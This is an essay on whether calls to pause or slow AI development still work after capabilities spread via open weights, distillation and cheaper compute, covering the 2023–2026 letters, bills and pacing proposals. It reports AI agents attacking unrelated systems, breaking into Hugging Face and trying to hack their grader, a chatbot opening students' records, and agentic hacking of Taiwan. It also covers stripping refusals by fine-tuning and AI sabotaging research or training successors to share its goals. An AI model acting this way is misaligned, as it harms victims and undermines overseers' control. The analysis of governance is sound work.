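# Whether calls to slow AI research still work once dangerous capabilities have spread

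## What is being asked for, and what has spread

Since 2023, researchers, AI company staff, executives and politicians have publicly called for AI development to slow down or pause. A common objection is that these calls come too late, because capable models are already stored on hard drives around the world and nobody can take them back. Whether this objection holds depends on what has spread and what each call would restrict. Most of the calls concern models more capable than those now in circulation.

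A call to slow AI is a public request, such as an open letter, an essay or a bill. The request, the policy it asks for and the effects of that policy are separate things. A pause, or moratorium, halts the training of AI systems above some level for a fixed or indefinite period. A slowdown, which AI companies now tend to call pacing, lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities grow. Nearly all the calls stem from worry about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI acting outside human control.

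### How developers make and release a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models, including unreleased ones. To make one, a developer gathers enormous amounts of text, code and other data and runs a training program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The program has the model predict the next fragment of the data, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to make later predictions slightly better. The weights hold what the model has learned. After this first phase, called pretraining, the developer trains the model further to make it useful and to make it refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon.

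The result is a file of weights and some software to run it. A company can keep the file for its own use, which matters more than it used to because models now help build their successors. It can also sell access over the internet. Customers then send requests to the company's servers and the weights never leave them, so the company can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or shut the service off. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI split its GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it.

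No such switch exists for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Its developer posts the file on a public site such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of open-weight models for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, write that these models come with "no undo button". Deleting the original does not affect the copies, which run without contact with the developer. A model's tendency to refuse lies in the same weights as its skills, so anyone who has the file can fine-tune it (train it a little more on new data) until the refusals go away, at little cost. Users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these safeguards. Meta's licence prohibited military use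 of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

Most "open" releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so people who download the model can run and alter it but, as Özcan and colleagues point out, cannot reproduce it from scratch. A release therefore gives people more or less the model's existing capability, but not the means of building the next, stronger model.

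### Four routes of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many others. Downloading a model's weights is the most visible route, but a developer behind the frontier, a follower, can also catch up by distillation. The follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error, so the copy costs much less than independent work would. Distillation needs only the access that customers have, so keeping weights secret does not prevent it. Anthropic treats the two routes differently. In the summer of 2026, the company called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while stating that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog.

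Methods also spread when developers publish papers, employees change jobs, and thieves break in. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, came from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Someone who learns a method still needs the data and compute (chips and chip time) to use it, but someone who steals a model's weights can skip training. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* by the technology writer Parekh (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 until January at the earliest, partly to make its weights harder to steal.

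The last route is the falling cost of compute. Chips do more calculation per dollar each year, and better training methods need less calculation for the same result. As an invented example, if a given level of capability costs $100 million to reach today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $3 million after five years, which a mid-sized company or a university could afford. This route stays open even if every leading developer stops, whereas distillation would eventually end because a follower that has matched the strongest model it can question has nothing left to copy.

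The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's model or an open-weight one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early call came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The request was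 narrower than its reputation suggests, since it left most AI research alone and, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), did not affect products already on the market. The letter also addressed the spread of AI models by asking policymakers, among other rules, for systems to track leaked models.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". They did not address the call to anyone in particular or set a fixed duration for the prohibition. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 prominent signatories on the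 first day, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The institute later listed 134,015 signatories.

The next large call came from inside the industry and asked for much less. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Their one request, reported in Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, by which they meant AI systems building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters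 that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September the requests became more demanding. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state legislators responsible for three state AI safety laws asked the frontier labs to agree at once on a shared framework for pacing. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Its two main parts, which press coverage sometimes merged, are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment. Individuals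 who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower bar than surpassing people, and the clause on modification would be directly relevant to open-weight models. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do this for a file on a company's servers, but hardly for one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

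Amodei had meanwhile gone further than the staff letter he had signed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

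- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

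On 30 November, Amodei followed the plan with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block training or deployment when safety has not kept up with capability. Under the speed limit, the newest element, a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

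The table orders the calls by how much they would restrain, from building the means to slow down, through speed limits, to a halt.

| Call | Asked of | What would happen to development |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July 2026 | US government | Nothing yet; governments and companies would gain the means to slow it later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies, then governments | Continues, at an agreed and verified pace |
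| Amodei, November 2026 | US lawmakers | Continues, with a 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs; failing them, governments | Training above GPT-4 stops for at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No one named | Work on superintelligence stops until two conditions hold |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | US Congress | Advanced development stops until rules exist; superintelligence stays banned |

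### What it would mean for a call to work

People who disagree about whether a call to slow AI research is effective are often answering different questions: whether the call changes policy, whether the policy slows development, or whether slower development reduces harm. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

The Sanders-Casar bill would very probably slow American developers, since it imposes a legal halt backed by prison terms, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judges that it faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Anthropic has adopted its voluntary measures, but it is unclear how much they slow anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delays with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He found that Anthropic's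 six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model understates this a little. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses how uncertain this estimate is.

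Whether a delay reduces harm depends on what people do with it. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra months would have been wasted. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making them safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an early pause followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

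"Too late" can answer either of the last two questions. It may mean that followers already have the weights, methods and chips they need, so limits on a few leading companies would not slow development as a whole. Or it may mean that limits would slow development but not reduce harm, because the harm will come from models people already have. The first claim depends on how much followers rely on the leaders, and the second on how much harm people can do with existing models, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Neither claim answers the question about policy, because a legislature can pass a law regardless of what has spread, though lawmakers who believe it is too late have less reason to try.

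The answer also depends on the capability threshold in each call. The 2023 signatories set theirs at GPT-4, which downloadable models have long since surpassed. The Statement's threshold is superintelligence, which Roll Call still described as theoretical in September 2026. Superintelligence cannot have spread yet if nobody has built it, so the objection to the Statement has to rest on a forecast that followers would build it anyway, either soon after the leaders or in their place.

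## The case that a slowdown comes too late

People who think it is too late to slow AI usually say so in a sentence or two. Written out in full and at its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities are in models that people already hold.
2. Nobody can recall those models.
3. A slowdown binds only those who obey it, and the people and governments most likely to misuse AI will not.
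4. A slowdown therefore leaves the danger in place and weakens those who would defend against it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about existing models. If they are true, a slowdown cannot remove the danger from models already in circulation, even if every government obeyed it, because halting training does not delete those models. Premise 3 extends the argument to future models, on the grounds that someone who ignores the rules will build them anyway. One can accept the argument about existing models and reject the one about future models.

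### The Free Beacon's reply to Mallaby and Sanders

The bluntest recent version of this argument is *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, published in August 2026. It was a reply to two people, one of whom was Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and the biographer of Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Mallaby had written in *Foreign Affairs* that AI had reached "a perilous moment" and that the world needed an equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, with safety principles negotiated between the United States, China and other powers.

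Mallaby's own argument includes much of premises 1 and 2. He warned that "follower labs" could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models, and that once someone has such a model, "no one is able to prevent them from using it". He took this as a reason to negotiate with China before such systems spread. The Free Beacon replied that they had already spread and that the "pausers" were "already too late", because Chinese hackers had used such a system against Taiwanese government websites.

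The Free Beacon's other target was Senator Sanders. On the day Mallaby's article appeared, Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. He was also promoting a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban building more AI computing power in the United States. The Free Beacon used premise 4 against him, arguing that a country under constant cyberattack needs its leading companies to stay ahead in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and that his policy would let other countries overtake them. It called the policy unilateral disarmament and added that the nuclear treaty had a poor record anyway.

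### What each premise needs to be true

Premise 1 holds only if the models in people's hands can do serious harm and also add to what attackers could do without them, an addition researchers call marginal risk. The attack on Taiwan is weaker evidence for this premise than the Free Beacon supposes.

CNN reported in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) that a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records over four days in July 2026. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using other software as it goes.) Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, said the agents changed tactics when something blocked them, and CNN reported that they decided what to do next without human intervention. Taiwan's digital ministry, however, described a mixture of manual work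 and AI assistance. Cris Thomas, a security researcher who spoke to Reuters for AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), warned against exaggeration, since a capable operator had still chosen the target and set the objective. The operator's skill matters a great deal because, if the attack needed an expert, the danger does not yet come from everyone who can download a model. Taiwan was also already a frequent target, with its National Security Bureau counting an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025.

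A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody has publicly shown that an open-weight model did the work. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that Dream recovered the structure around the model, but the model itself remains unknown. The attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two publicly available frameworks (programs for organising AI models into a team). A framework can run on a downloaded model or on one that a company rents out over the internet. If the attackers rented theirs, the company could have cut them off, and the case has no bearing on premise 2. Neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government would name China as the source, though simplified Chinese in the attackers' internal documents led experts to suspect a link.

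*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, provides better evidence for premise 1. Lee found that the downloadable model GLM 5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, so it had a strong hint about where the flaws were. Nobody can take the model back now that people can download it. The finding covers only one kind of cyberattack, though, and premise 1 would need separate evidence for biological weapons or for AI acting outside human control.

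Premise 2 is the strongest of the four. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that open weights remove "the possibility of gatekeeping". *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) adds that better safety methods will not fix older models, and expects people in 2035 to get past the safeguards on today's models easily. But a model that nobody can recall may still become less dangerous. An attack on a known browser flaw stops working once users install the fix, although the same model can look for other flaws. Biological knowledge is a harder case, because Mcmurchie expects it to be just as deadly in 2035 as it is now. Premise 2 therefore supports the argument over time only if the world also remains vulnerable to the capabilities that have spread.

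The case for premise 3 is mostly about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it briefly on 8 September 2026, in a remark recorded by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants international limits on AI because American law would make American companies obey them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not (NIPP 2026). R Street, a free-market think tank, focuses on detection. Its *AI Dialogue with China* compares limits on AI research with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of warships. It argues that AI research has no equivalent of tonnage, and that a compliant programme looks the same as a cheating one.

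Premise 3 requires that a capable developer would refuse or cheat, and that other countries couldn't detect this or do anything about it. Neither is certain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges the Chinese government unlikely to accept constraints on its AI development. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China's objection would be to a deal that left it permanently in second place, and that the United States could use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

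The premise also seems stronger than it is when "those who will not obey" refers to both criminals and governments. Criminals would ignore any law, but they lack the chips to train a frontier model, so a limit on training hardly depends on their obedience. Some governments have the chips, or have companies that do, but other governments can bargain with them or pressure them.

Premise 4 holds only if defenders have better models than attackers and the slowdown would take away that advantage. Whether it would depends heavily on the proposal. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would limit the computing power available to American defenders along with everyone else. Amodei's waiting period would restrict only the use of a much stronger model to build the next one, so on the day the wait began, a company could presumably give the new model to people who secure software.

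### Three different things that may be out

"Too late" can mean that the harmful tools have already spread, that the knowledge and chips needed to build them have spread, or that the race has too much momentum to stop. The Free Beacon moves between all three meanings in a few paragraphs, but each would defeat a different proposal.

If the harmful tools are already out, any plan to contain existing hacking capabilities has failed. That includes the part of Mallaby's treaty that he hoped would stop open-weight hacking models from spreading, at least for the models released so far. But this does not undermine the Statement on Superintelligence or a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, because those would restrict development that has not happened yet. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves such models,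 calls stopping frontier development "a very specific ask" that requires no ban on open weights.

Mallaby has argued that AI knowledge and chips have already spread. According to The Wire China, he wrote in *The New York Times* after a trip to China that American export controls on AI chips had failed, and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, a summary of the piece, says Chinese firms got around the controls by renting data-centre capacity abroad, combining older chips in large numbers and quickly copying advances from American labs, and their models now trail American ones by months.

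The spread of dangerous capabilities defeats policies that depend on keeping others from building advanced AI, such as export controls or a slowdown by American companies alone, which would be safe only as long as those companies kept their lead. It does not defeat a treaty, and Mallaby considers it the reason to have one. He would give up the chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. Whether that could work depends on how many parties can build a frontier model. Two governments can negotiate, but if any mid-sized company could train such a model, there would be no clear set of parties to negotiate with, and a treaty would also come too late.

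August (2026), an auditor of AI systems, makes the most careful version of the momentum claim in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. She thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country "can afford to stop first". She instead proposes that governments require companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. None of these rules would require anyone to slow down. Her first example is a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it, but no rule required them to record the incident, and it was discovered only because the university had chosen to hire her as an auditor. She sees the same gap on a larger scale in the case of the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer,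 after company staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

If August is right about momentum, appeals to voluntary restraint will fail, including the 2023 letter's request to the labs and the New York legislators' letter of September 2026. But the AI company employees who published their letter in July started from almost the same premise and drew the opposite conclusion, that governments should build the means to slow down together. "Nobody can go first" is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a law or treaty under which everyone slows down at the same time, unless one also makes the political prediction that no such law or treaty will ever pass.

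Momentum also has little to do with how late a slowdown comes. Rivalry between companies and countries would have made a pause hard in 2023, before very dangerous capabilities had spread, and it could ease in future even if many had spread by then. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), Mallaby's history of the field ends with competition overriding the people and personal commitments that stood for safety. Yet when Mounk asked him in an interview whether everything now depends on the natural tendency of the technology, Mallaby called that "too fatalistic". In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he describes American policymakers as pursuing three conflicting goals: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. On that account, the race continues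 partly because of choices that governments can change.

### The same objection in 2023

Within days, the open letter of March 2023 met the objection that it came too late. The journalist Mark Sullivan wrote in *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the AI genie was "already well out of the bottle". His main evidence was that OpenAI had begun letting developers build GPT-4 into their own apps and connect ChatGPT to their own data and services. He added that much generative AI research was already available through open-source models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complained that the moratorium did nothing about the public products, where the danger might lie.

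Sullivan's evidence did not fit his metaphor very well. In March 2023, OpenAI could have switched GPT-4 off, and the models that nobody could recall were much weaker. Narayanan's complaint has held up better because he objected that the letter restricted the wrong activity, not that it came too late.

Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that people are terrible at foresight and learn by trial and error, that a moratorium would delay large benefits while doing little for safety, and that China was unlikely to join. The article did not claim that it was too late for a pause. Its point about China is premise 3, which, like the momentum claim, could be true at any time, including before any dangerous capability has spread.

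The Free Beacon's evidence that a slowdown comes too late dates from July 2026. If dangerous capabilities spread at roughly that time, they had not spread by March 2023, and people who said "too late" then were wrong about which capabilities mattered. Alternatively, some harmful capability had spread by 2023 and more has spread since. Lateness is then a matter of degree, and there was still much left to prevent when people first said it was too late. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed the letter, took this second view at the time. He told Sullivan that the world should have acted on climate change thirty years earlier and that waiting makes it harder and the damage greater, but that hardly anyone concludes that acting now is pointless.

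His comparison with climate change is only partly useful, because every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces the damage, whereas releasing one sufficiently capable model may be enough to spread a dangerous capability. Holding back the second and third such models then achieves much less. For any one capability, a slowdown can suddenly become too late, though across the whole range of possible capabilities this happens gradually. A false alarm in 2023 does not make the alarm of 2026 false, because a slowdown will eventually come too late for almost any capability that developers keep releasing.

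### The objectors' best reply

Even if all of this was true in 2023, there is still a strong case that a slowdown now comes too late. Downloadable models long ago surpassed GPT-4, where the signatories drew the line. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that by December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about four months and observes that the gap "resets every release cycle". If so, the claim that "the worst capabilities are not out yet" is true for only a few months at a time, and downloadable models will pass any new line too.

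The objector can then put a number on premise 4. Suppose defenders have the best proprietary models, attackers have the best downloadable ones, and the defenders' lead is 93 days. If American companies stop for six months while developers elsewhere continue at their usual pace, the attackers catch up after about three months. For the remaining three months, the defenders have no lead and may fall behind.

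A slowdown would also come at a bad time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave of critical software vulnerabilities disclosed that October as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess is that more people and resources are going into patching the internet, and he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. An objector would say that the people doing this patching should be the last to have their tools frozen.

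In this form, the argument is that a slowdown now would do defenders more harm than good, which is a more modest claim than saying it comes too late, and much harder to dismiss. But it assumes that developers elsewhere would keep advancing at their usual pace. Raschka and Mozilla measured the lag while the leading companies kept advancing, so followers always had a stronger model to learn from. Nobody has yet observed how fast followers advance without one. danielms doubts that they could take over the most dangerous part of the work, having AI systems improve their own successors, because it requires more computing power than they have.

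## The case that slowing still prevents the worst dangers

People who still want a slowdown usually accept that it cannot affect models already in circulation. They argue that it can delay capabilities nobody has built yet, which they think pose most of the danger. For example, an AI system that can do all the work of a frontier company's researchers does not yet exist, so a rule about training could still affect when it arrives.

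Companies have built some models and kept them for internal use. A rule can still restrict these models, since a company that holds the only copy of the weights can stop using them.

### Why the worst may still be unbuilt

The biggest danger, according to danielms, is recursive self-improvement that continues until an AI system is too powerful for anyone to contain. Current open-weight models are not about to start that loop, danielms argues, because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work long enough on their own. The systems inside frontier companies are much better at AI research, so danielms asks for a halt only at the frontier. Because danielms believes companies will not restrain themselves, the halt would have to come from Congress, through the Sanders-Casar bill.

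The strength of this argument depends on its ranking of dangers. Someone who worries more about biological weapons will find it less persuasive, because they care about when a model first gives a novice enough help to make such a weapon, and whether its weights get out. A halt reduces that danger only if this hasn't already happened. The argument is also about today's open-weight models. As compute gets cheaper, more developers will be able to afford the research that danielms thinks is out of their reach, so a halt confined to the present leaders would become less effective over time.

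Astral Codex Ten, whose author is neutral about open weights, reaches a similar conclusion about AI takeover with a different argument. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. The big companies therefore don't have the situation under control, so there is no safe situation for hobbyists with downloaded models to spoil. If the companies did have it under control, they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before open-weight models caught up. In either case, a great deal depends on what happens at the frontier.

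The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, calls for a much longer halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no robust way to control it, and that human extinction is the likely result. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, for instance by monitoring specialised chips. Governments would later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophe.

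Barnett and Scher think the Off Switch should appeal even to people who doubt that anyone will need the Halt. The Off Switch is a stronger version of what the AI company employees asked for in July 2026. Barnett and Scher compare their plan with a US government race for superintelligence, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate only the Halt as having a low risk of losing control of AI, and they rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium. These ratings are their own judgement, and they already favoured a halt. They concede that the Halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. The last concession is probably the most important, because a moratorium that ends when researchers have learned enough depends on that research succeeding.

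### What the extra time would buy

In 2023, Amodei saw no use for extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

According to Amodei, agents in the swarm in the OpenAI incident sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Researchers can now look for what in the training produced a failure like that, change it, and see whether the behaviour returns. They had no such behaviour to study in 2023. This is a good reason to think that extra time is more useful now than it was then, though it doesn't show how much an extra year would improve safety. Amodei believes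 a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he offers no estimate to support this.

Outside evaluators also need time. Amodei wants them to check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks on one question, whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That is about as long as the whole waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published by the British government body that tests frontier models, warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. If a company releases or deploys its next model before evaluators have finished examining the last one, their findings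 come too late to change much.

The remaining benefit of slowing is political. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation is surely good. Legislatures may not use the extra time, but if the public first hears of a capability after a company has built and used it, people can only react to it.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

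Most calls to slow AI don't explain how a government would do it. *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland's AI Futures Project published about a week after the staff letter of July 2026, fills in much of the detail. It sets out four options for regulating American companies, from easy to difficult, all of which the group describes as tentative. The group would try them roughly in that order, choosing either the second or the third.

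The easiest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies keep to themselves. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their compute only to answer outside customers' requests and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies would keep earning money from existing models but could not train better ones. They could still make a little progress by stockpiling data for later training and finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap that the government could impose today with almost no preparation.

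The next option divides up the compute. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of it on outside customers, for example, and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies could cheat by relabeling ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator would have trouble objecting, since much research is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and give the benefit to its competitors. Auditors would approve a few exceptions, such as code that reveals how a company designs its models.

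Companies might also try to get research out of the 70%, for example by having a friendly customer use their model to generate training data and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. It would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on making models more capable, and raise it once the publication rules worked. It still expects some leakage. In estimating the effects, it assumed that the published safety research would improve models as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on improving them.

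Under the third option, companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period is about a quarter to a third as long. The longer wait would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would also probably get to use each model before it helps build the next one.

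The more new models speed up AI research, the more the nine-month rule slows development, because researchers have to use old ones. If new models hardly speed it up, researchers lose little, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule. Auditors would have to decide when a model's work counts as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do with some trial and error.

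The last option is a cap on risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average below a limit, for instance 1% a month. A company could then go faster when it had good evidence of safety, or choose a design that was ten times less efficient but easier to control. Unlike a limit on compute, a cap on risk would also give the company a strong reason to withdraw a model that tried to make its successor loyal to it, and to find out why it had done so.

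The AI Futures Project thinks this cap would be the best system if governments ran it well, but also the easiest to run badly. It depends on the judgement of assessors. Companies would lobby them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a firm it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but cheating on them is easier to prove. Their main fault is that most of the time they add comes while models are still relatively weak. The group wants that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. The nine-month rule has better timing than compute shares but is still worse than a well-run cap.

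The group would start slowing AI research aggressively around when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to slow aggressively now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them want a moderate trial slowdown now, partly because AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. The trial would also give officials and auditors some practice.

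#### What the 75% and 40% figures mean

To show how the risk cap might work, the AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, going from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the cap could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It gives these numbers "for the sake of example". They don't come from a study, so they aren't evidence that a slowdown would reduce the risk by a particular amount.

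If three frontier companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the combined chance over 18 months is about 42%, close to the group's figure. But slowing down makes the period longer. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and regulators would need a stricter limit to keep it at 40%. Slowing a company makes it safer only if its monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the period grows.

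Even in an example from the group that supports it, American regulation leaves a risk that no other industry would accept. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It would prefer an international agreement, which it thinks could gain years or even decades. It thinks the United States acting alone would gain about a year before China caught up.

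### Belrose's objections

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Her first reason was that safety researchers learn by testing methods on real models and fixing what fails. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She compared this to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and so worked on theory and toy experiments. She thought most of that work had come to little, including work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is now asking for a halt.

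Belrose and Amodei both thought that researchers could learn too little from the models of 2023. The reply to Belrose is that this has changed, and that researchers limited to the models of 2026 would have years of useful work. Three of the four options also let companies keep building stronger models at a slower pace, and one of them reserves a quarter of all compute for safety research. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against a slowdown of a year or two.

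This objection is much stronger against a halt of decades. Researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from existing models. They would then have to establish that a far more capable system was safe without building one, using theory and weaker models, which is roughly where Belrose thinks the field was stuck before 2020. Barnett and Scher accept that getting the necessary assurance could be extraordinarily difficult. They can answer that being stuck is better than being extinct, and they are right if extinction is the likely alternative. The remaining disagreement is about how likely extinction is.

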